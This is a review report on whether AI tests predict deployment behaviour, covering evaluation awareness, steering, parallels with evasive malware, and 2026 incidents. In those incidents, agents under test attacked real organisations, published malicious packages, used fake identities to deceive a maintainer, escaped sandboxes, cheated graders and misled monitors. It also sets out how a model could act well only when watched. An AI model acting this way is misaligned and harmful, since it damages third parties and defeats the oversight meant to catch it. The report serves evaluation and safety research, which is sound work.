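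peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days, and because runs were expensive it used only the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments. The result is also easier to reconcile with OpenAI's than it first appears. The added line did more than announce a test: it hinted that the test was about conduct, which is the kind of information that moved the success rate in Hsu and Arnesen's study. The drop of 27 points may even understate Δ, since Fable 5.2 could have recognised some of the honeypots without help.

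Fable 5.2 had seemed unusually honest on a wider set of honeypots, where it cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But when peralice gave it an ordinary coding task whose grader had exploitable flaws, it exploited them. One task is weak evidence, but it gives a reason to doubt that the low cheating rate on the honeypots would hold elsewhere.

Writing "you are now in deployment" into a test may do little to change whether a model thinks it is being tested. For *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers trained a model to print a marker whenever it took a situation for a test. Telling the model that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, and telling it that the scenario was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect. The researchers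 suggest that this is because people can evaluate a deployed model too.

### Experiments that change realism or activations

Evaluators can also make the scenario more believable without changing the instructions. Anthropic tried this in Petri, a tool in which one model audits another in simulated situations, by adding a classifier that checks whether a scenario is realistic and by rewriting implausible scenarios by hand. Both changes reduced the rate of evaluation awareness across 10 models, tested with two auditors and three judges. But rewriting a scenario can also change how tempting or difficult the situation is, which might be the real cause of any change in behaviour.

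Steering changes a model's activations instead of rewriting the scenario. Researchers compare the activations on contrasting examples, such as tests and real conversations, to find a direction *v* that separates them. While the model runs, they add *λv* to its activations at some layer, where *λ* sets the strength and sign of the change. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues on a model trained to act differently in tests. Steering made the model behave in a test more as it did in deployment, even though the prompt still contained a clue that it was being tested.

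That is causal evidence, but it comes from a model that researchers had built to have the problem. In an ordinary model, *v* may capture more than recognition of a test. Many test prompts are harmful requests, so the direction that separates them from real chats may overlap with the direction that makes the model refuse. Adding *λv* would then change refusals directly, even if recognising the test had no effect on the model's behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal* cites evidence that steering a model along directions for quite different properties alters its resistance to misuse because of this kind of overlap.

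A model might pay attention to tests to hide its aims or to please the people running the experiment. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20b towards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it towards scheming. Models fine-tuned to be more sycophantic also seemed better at spotting clues that they were being tested.

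A test overstates the danger if the model misbehaves because it thinks the researchers hope to see that, and understates it if the model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking. Evidence that a model recognises a test doesn't by itself show which is happening.

### Malware that behaves well under analysis

Security analysts have faced a similar problem for decades. They run a suspicious program in a sandbox to see what it does, but some malware checks for signs of analysis first. If it finds any, it may crash, stall or imitate a harmless program, and it attacks only on a victim's machine. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues argue in *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) that evaluators of AI agents should prepare for the same behaviour. They consider it plausible when an agent works over many steps, can examine its environment with tools, and is under some pressure in training or selection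 to appear safe.

The comparison with malware holds even if an agent has no bad intentions. People write malware to do harm and hide it, whereas an agent could learn to act differently in tests just because training rewarded it for doing so. Aonzo and colleagues cite "sleeper agent" experiments in which researchers deliberately trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a different year in the prompt. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. These experiments show that a model can be trained to behave this way, but not that ordinary training would cause it to.

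*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) notes that malware usually looks for technical signs of an analysis environment, while the signs of an AI test may be spread through the meaning of a scenario, with no sharp line between test and use. In both cases, if a system can detect when it is being inspected, good behaviour under inspection can't prove that it is harmless. Making the sandbox more realistic makes detection harder but still possible.

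AISI's worry about empty environments has a close counterpart in computer security, where experience with malware suggests that keeping a test environment convincing takes a lot of effort. Analysts once worried mostly that malware would detect a virtual machine, but many ordinary systems are now virtual too. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) looked instead for traces of normal use. It checked seven sandbox systems and three real machines for 450 traces that AI software leaves on a computer. Twelve appeared on the real machines and in none of the sandboxes. Faking such traces convincingly took far more effort than detecting a shallow fake.

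Aonzo and colleagues recommend that evaluators run the same tasks in several set-ups and report the worst result. They also suggest giving the agent production-like tools with irreversible actions blocked, treating repeated attempts to examine the environment as a warning sign, and repeating tests at unpredictable times after release. If an agent behaves differently across set-ups, something in the set-up is affecting it. Consistent behaviour is less informative, because every set-up may look like a test to the agent. All six of OpenAI's traditional test sets looked like tests to GPT-5.2.

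### Can a safe test resemble a dangerous opportunity?

There may be a limit to how closely a test can imitate deployment. Evaluators who don't yet trust a model must keep it from causing serious harm during the test, whereas a useful deployment gives it some power to affect the world, and therefore to do harm. This difference remains however realistic the test is in other ways, and a capable model with harmful aims could exploit it by behaving well whenever its actions can do no damage.

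Such a model could treat every doubtful case as a test and wait for an opportunity too consequential or elaborate for anyone to have faked, so it would not need to classify every situation correctly. Once deployed, it may have a billion interactions in which to find such an opportunity, far more than any evaluator can run as tests.

The argument also undermines attempts to measure the problem. The direct way to learn whether an unreleased model can recognise a real deployment is to deploy it, but evaluators are still deciding whether to do that. They can use probes and the model's written reasoning instead, but they have to check those methods against deployment data too.

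Even a capable model may not always be able to tell a test from real deployment, because a difference in consequences helps only if the model can detect it before acting. For example, a simulated payment tool can record a transfer without sending any money and return the same confirmation as a real one. The model might discover the deception later, by checking a balance or waiting for a reply that never comes, but the evaluators will already have seen what it did.

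Williams and colleagues have some evidence that a safe simulation can be hard for a model to distinguish from real use. To forecast misbehaviour, they took real past conversations and had the model write the next reply again. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12% of these reruns as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In a harder trial with coding agents at OpenAI, another model simulated the tools. A version of GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation of a job from a pair in which the other was simulated. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no special help. That rose to 49.5%, about chance, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code as it stood then, past tool outputs and read-only network services.

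This is good evidence that current models don't recognise every safe imitation of real deployment. It is much weaker evidence about a model that actively tries to find out whether it is being tested, because GPT-5.4 judged finished records and could not test the environment, and each comparison covered only the last turn of a job.

### Mock tests and mock deployments

One proposal is to build a safe mock test and a safe mock deployment, then measure how well a model tells them apart. But both are tests, and a model could recognise both as tests, behave well in them, and still misbehave in a real deployment.

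A stronger version of the reply has evaluators make the mock pair easier to tell apart than a real test and a real deployment. A model that can't tell the mock pair apart should then fail on the real pair too. The reasoning is valid, but evaluators can rarely be confident that the mock pair is easier, because one overlooked clue could make the real pair trivially easy to separate. For instance, if every test carries a date from before the model's release, a later date would identify deployment, and designers who missed that clue would leave it out of the mock pair. The model might also fail on the mock pair on purpose.

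Average accuracy is the wrong measure because it can hide a model's ability to recognise a small share of deployments. Imagine a model that is certain about 1% of the mock deployments and guesses about everything else, including all the mock tests. It would be right 50.25% of the time overall. Ten thousand trials have a margin of error of about one percentage point, so evaluators would conclude that it was guessing. Yet it could misbehave in that 1% of deployments and never in a test. Evaluators should therefore look at the cases in which a model is most confident that it is in deployment, and check whether it is right.

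A variant of the proposal replaces the untrusted model with people, who explore a mock test and a mock deployment and compare the two. The mock deployment has real power, including internet access and a computing cluster. Evaluators then train a classifier on records of these explorations, since a model may detect patterns in text that people miss. If neither the people nor the classifier can tell the two environments apart, a model of roughly expert human ability probably can't either.

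Using people avoids the risks of giving an untrusted model real power and of the model failing deliberately. But it is expensive, and people may not explore as a model would. A model that infers a lot from a few words could use those inferences to decide where to look next, but the classifier receives only what the people found. The method also provides no bound for a model far more capable than the people standing in for it.

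Mock pairs are more useful for finding unrealistic tests than for certifying realistic ones. If a model easily tells a mock test from a mock deployment, the evaluators know that the test is unrealistic and can study which features revealed it as a test.

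## What happened when agents under test reached real systems?

A model can also mistake a real system for part of a test. In 2026, Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI each disclosed that agents in their hacking evaluations had acted against real organisations. The evaluators were measuring ability, but the incidents also showed how the models behaved when their actions had real consequences, which tests of conduct are supposed to predict.

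### Four incidents at Anthropic

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the security company Irregular. In these hacking tests, which were like AISI's, the agent had to find a string of text hidden on a fictional company's computer. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access but did not say which systems it should leave alone. A configuration error had left the internet accessible. Each agent worked alone, for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run. The table summarises the incidents as Anthropic described them in a September 2026 alignment assessment.

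| Model | Runs | What led it to a real system | What it did there | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into an outside system and read one person's data | It used up its tokens |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | In that run, it lost access |
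| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | A document in the exercise mentioned a software package that did not exist | Published a malicious package under that name in a public software library; 15 outside systems installed it, and one exposed a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | 1 | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

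Anthropic looked for such cases after OpenAI disclosed one of its own on July 21. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, covers six runs found among the 141,006 searched. That search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the Opus 4.6 run. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many outside cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

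### From operational failure to misalignment

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It had told the models they had no internet access, so it thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat everything they found as simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it then knew about, had stopped without prompting.

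By August 31, Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The September assessment calls them biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify carrying on, and recklessness, which means pursuing a task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic also said its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

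Anthropic still thinks none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. But the open connection explains only how the agents reached outsiders, not why they attacked them. Why they attacked matters more for predicting behaviour in deployment, where agents are often given internet access on purpose.

### Was it reasonable to believe in a simulation?

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet it had reached was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and not acceptable. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

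To test whether the evidence supported that conclusion, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of tool output from the run, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run Mythos 5 had clearly said this about the output of only 1% of its actions. The research model did better. While deliberating about whether the internet was real, it took 31% of the evidence as a sign that it was, compared with 66% for a separate copy that saw each item alone.

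Some of this difference is reasonable, because the separate copies had not read a prompt ruling out internet access. Suppose a model starts out 99% confident that it is in a simulation, then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet. It should still be about 91% confident that it is in a simulation. But after three independent pieces of evidence that strong, its confidence should fall to about 9%. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and never systematically tested its conclusion.

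Anthropic's researchers also stopped the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it almost never did, even though the evidence that the internet was real had grown. The model acknowledged possible harm more often when the researchers described the question as a private note (27% of answers) than when they did not (13%).

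Anthropic also looked for signs of hidden doubt in the model's activations. It found some, but considers them inconclusive because the tools that translate activations into words can produce made-up explanations.

### Rerunning the incidents with one clue changed

A single transcript can't show which clue caused an action, so Anthropic used resampling, which means rerunning a model from a chosen point in a recorded task, sometimes after editing the record.

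Opus 4.7 had written during its run that it was dealing with a real website and real users, but it assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. When Anthropic reran it from the unedited record, it acted against the company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record for a business that had existed for years made almost no difference, at 67%. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases Opus 4.7 read without changing anything. A firm note from the operator forbidding access cut the rate to zero. Opus 4.7's conduct depended on whether it thought it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it thought the target was real.

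When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger evidence that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. An explicit statement that the host was live and not part of the exercise did stop it from publishing the package by its original route, but in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

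These results complicate the usual advice to make tests more realistic. An evaluator who judged realism by counting a model's remarks about simulation would have recorded a large improvement in realism with Mythos 5, even though the model's behaviour did not change. With Opus 4.7, an evaluator might have spent months making a target more convincing when the important variable was a line about permission.

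The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the decision. It never stopped without a reminder. A short test usually puts the rule close to the decision, so it could greatly overstate how well an agent will follow the same rule hours into a job.

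In the July account, the research model stopped after recognising a real company, but resampling showed that this was a poor basis for expecting it to stop. When rerun from the point where it had recognised the company, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions, but it might carry on indefinitely if its decisions were strongly correlated. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

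The research model was much more likely to stop when it had an approved way to do so. Anthropic edited the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every rerun, the model then stopped within four turns of finding its target gone. The Opus 4.6 run also supports this, since that model tried to abandon the task eight times before the run ended.

All these rates are for models already far into an attack. The record contained hours of their earlier actions, which could have encouraged them to continue. In the longer reruns, another Claude model also invented the tools' replies. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about how often a model would start such an attack, though they are good evidence about which clues mattered at those points.

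### Repeating the scenario from the beginning

To study whole runs, Anthropic built a simulated version in which a language model, acting as an automated auditor, imitated the internet and gave the agent an exercise it could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. The evaluators counted the runs in which the agent took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

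There are several reasons not to expect the same rates in deployment. The auditor tries to provoke misconduct, so it probably finds more than a fixed environment would. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users set tasks that are impossible within the rules. Finally, the simulation did not exactly repeat the incidents, because it set limits on where to look and the original exercises did not.

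The most awkward problem is that a model in the simulation is right to think that nothing is real. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Suppose a model recognises a simulation in 90% of runs, mistakes a real environment for a simulation in 20%, and does harm only when it thinks nothing is real, in half of those runs. It would do harm in 45% of simulated runs and 10% of real ones. Believing it was being tested would then make the model behave worse, the reverse of what peralice found with honeypots.

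That calculation assumes the belief causes the harm. For Mythos 5, the belief may partly be an excuse, because in the resampling experiments its actions stayed the same when its stated belief changed. In 24% of its harmful runs in the simulation, it treated the infrastructure as real but the people it met as bots or actors. If a model adopts whatever explanation lets it continue, a real environment offers less protection than the calculation suggests.

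The finding that Mythos 5 behaved worse than its successors is better supported than any of the individual rates, because it also appeared in a different set of tasks. These were ordinary software and data tasks that an agent could finish only by testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross those limits in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. But the newer models' improvement was uneven. When Anthropic placed Opus 5 in the research model's transcript just before the attack on neighbouring systems, Opus 5 almost always went ahead with it.

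### What the tests before release had missed

Anthropic's alignment tests had not indicated that Mythos 5 might behave this badly. They had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real, and that had no solution within its scope. Anthropic has since added one and is adapting its tests to include runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

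Besides their limited coverage, the existing tests failed to flag an important choice in training. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a blocked task could not be done. The version without these tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and its scores were generally comparable to those of the previous model, Mythos Preview. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

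Anthropic now considers leaving out those training tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it with more of those tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This supports Anthropic's view that the training helped, although the copy was not the version Anthropic had rejected.

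Even tests written with the incidents in mind can rank models differently, so a company that tracked only one score could misjudge which model was more likely to cause harm. Opus 4.6 scored worse than Mythos 5 for biased reasoning, but it took severely harmful actions in 21% of the simulated exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5.

The problem was harder to find because it appeared in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 4% chance of including one of them. But four of the six came from the same exercise, so an evaluator who repeated that exercise and read the transcripts would have had a far better chance of finding the problem than one who sampled widely.

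### The safeguards that were switched off

The models kept their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to released models. Anthropic later ran several safeguards over the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

Anthropic's hacking filters would have blocked all three models, mostly because the instructions openly asked for an attack. The filters also flagged more than 40% of turns when given only the models' actions. A separate filter in Anthropic's coding product, which checks for dangerous actions by an agent, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests this figure was low because the research model's attack looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

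A monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact would probably have missed Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 1% of them because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The same biased reasoning could therefore lead a model to do harm and stop a monitor from reporting it.

Ordinary users of the released models would have been much less likely to see such an attack succeed. But this is evidence about the whole product, not the model's own behaviour. Organisations that use a model with some filters removed, as AI companies and evaluators do, can't count on the same protection.

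### AISI's agents on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. As usual in its misuse tests, AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off some safety filters.

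In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox itself, but the sandbox did not contain them because AISI had not restricted the internet connection.

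Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 21% of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 3% of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5's rate was far below the 82% in Anthropic's simulation and far above one in 23,500. The three rates count different things, in different exercises with different chances to do harm, so each means little without a description of the conditions that produced it. AISI's runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

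The set-up contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to think that the exercise had no solution within its scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it assumed that models with alignment training would not need the instruction. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

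It is harder to say what the agents thought they were doing. According to AISI's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 suggests that the model's written reasoning alone will not be enough to tell.

### OpenAI's agents and the message board

OpenAI's agents reached the internet without anyone connecting them, by mistake or by design. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied software to their sandboxes and exploited them to get out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they also turned the service into a message board, where agents working on separate tasks exchanged discoveries. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. An unreleased research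 model drove most of the attack.

The test, ExploitGym, had 898 hacking tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. Many agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but had read online that the grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

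Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings: about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a way to cheat on every task within four hours and spent days trying to make the grader accept it.

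The agents' earlier behaviour was a better warning than any test. OpenAI staff had seen an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July did not understand the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. OpenAI had not used its system for monitoring models' reasoning in these evaluations. It later found that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

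OpenAI also built a test that measures how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. With ChatGPT's scaffold and system prompt, the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100. But if the original rate were 10%, a hundredfold reduction would still leave one attempt in every 1,000 tasks of this kind.

Anthropic recreated a simplified form of the attack, including a message board with notes from other agents. None of its released models attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its training tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. This shows that the test can detect the tendency, which makes the released models' results more informative. The test is still a small imitation of the incident, which involved hundreds of agents over several days.

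### Who can check these explanations?

Most of the evidence about causes comes from the companies whose models were involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at July 7 to 13. Those dates leave out the message board's origins in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

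Anthropic signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR's October review of Anthropic's wider risk report was separate and lighter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report, so it is not an independent check on the resampling results.

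METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can examine what that model wrote and did. But neither Anthropic's research model nor the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack is meant for public release, so outsiders can't change a clue and rerun either model unless the developers give them access.

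## How well do capability scores predict results outside the test?

The incidents of 2026 were too few to show how accurately tests of conduct predict behaviour. Capability scores are easier to check, because many people use AI models for work whose results researchers can measure. The best comparisons come from randomised trials in a biology laboratory and on software projects. In cybersecurity, the outcomes are real attacks, which nobody can randomise. Loss of human control over AI still has no outcome to compare with a score.

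### A biology trial with 153 beginners

By mid-2025, leading language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge, protocol design and troubleshooting. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models help beginners do laboratory work. Between June 26 and August 22, 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

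The participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without access (6.6%).

The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The exception was finishing the DNA assembly, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Hong and colleagues had chosen these models partly for their scores on written tests that included DNA assembly.

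A written test measures what a model knows when an expert asks a precise question, while a trial of this kind measures how much the model adds to what a beginner can already do with a search engine and videos. Even a model with a perfect test score can add almost nothing if the hard part is keeping cells free of contamination, or if the beginner can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

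Hong and colleagues also suggest that participants did not make full use of the models' abilities. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded an image. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but this is weak evidence against the explanation, because the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help.

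### What the trial leaves open

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect on the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and practised forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. There were so few successes in either group that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which means the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. If they had doubled the odds of success, which would raise a rate of 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

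After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This range makes a very large effect in mid-2025 unlikely, but the true effect could be anything from a modest handicap to a considerable benefit.

The models are also old. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for the most capable models, or for models connected to better tools. The participants were beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about people with some training. On the other hand, they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have stopped some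 of them in real life.

### Did AI make software developers faster?

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). The best models at the time could complete 40% to 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked bug-fixing benchmark, without help.

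These results are compatible because benchmark scores don't include the time people spend on failed attempts. Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes 35. If the agent succeeds half the time and the developer does the task by hand when it fails, the average is 35 + 0.5 × 60 = 65 minutes, which is slower than working without the agent. In general, an agent saves time only if instructing it and checking its work takes less than the time the task takes by hand multiplied by the agent's success rate.

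METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the 10 developers who had taken part before, AI cut the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

METR considers these figures very weak evidence about the size of the change, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people more selective. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved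 the most time, so METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), suggests how much this could matter. It deliberately gives more weight to the kinds of task and developer with high speedups, and finds an overall speedup of 20%, compared with about 6% in METR's data as a whole. The same problem may have affected the first trial to some extent. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes leaving out tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones.

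Asking developers directly avoids the problem of withheld tasks, but people find it hard to estimate how much AI changes the speed and value of their work. METR (2026) surveyed people about both and treats the answers as a flawed complement to other evidence. Gains in speed can also differ from gains in value. Some developers in the second trial had started choosing tasks that suited the agent, and finishing many more of those tasks does not necessarily produce much more value.

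### Code that passes the tests and code that people accept

The trials compared people with and without AI, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the benchmark's grader. METR (2026) isolated the grader's effect by having people judge the same code. Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes that agents had written for three projects in SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Almost all of the changes had passed the automated tests.

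People's judgements vary, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose code they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. The models' adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment.

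Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the bug. METR concludes that someone who reads a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" will overestimate how useful the agent is without more feedback or better instructions. It does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code, because the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the code after a review.

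Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write a project's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. METR looked for this problem in a small sample and found it in one of 27 issues, too few to offset the code that the grader wrongly passed. The set-up in which the models ran may matter more. METR had taken its code from runs by the research organisation Epoch AI, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* records that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits. The same models might have satisfied more maintainers with the upgrade.

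The most recent of the five models in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Maintainers' scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the grader's, which would mean the benchmark was becoming less informative. But the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it shrank to four points a year, with a very large margin of error, when METR counted only models that had been the best at their release.

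### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published success rates for agents doing its own research work. In October 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives 23% for March.

METR's time-horizon test would have suggested a higher success rate. When METR counted cheating as failure, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours in June, and the lower end of the confidence interval was five hours. Even a model with a five-hour horizon should succeed on more than half of tasks that take two to four hours. OpenAI's researchers were probably using models at least as capable by October, yet the success rate was slightly below half.

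One likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can check the results, while a task inside a company depends on the company's code, its past decisions and what a colleague wants. The two sets of times may also not be comparable. METR's come from professionals who were given the same instructions as the agent, and OpenAI's are estimates for work that its staff may know well. Staff also choose which tasks to hand over. They might pick the ones an agent is likely to finish, which would raise the rate. They might also give it tasks it will probably fail, because trying takes little effort, and that would lower the rate.

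The 46% average also covers a wide range of results. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. The average would therefore be a poor basis for planning either kind of work.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A success rate of 80% could mean that an agent always completes the same four fifths of its tasks, or that it fails at any task one time in five. Someone who relies on the agent needs to know which. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four closely related versions. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

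If a model is right in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that at least one of *k* runs drawn from them is right is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance that all *k* are right is

pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

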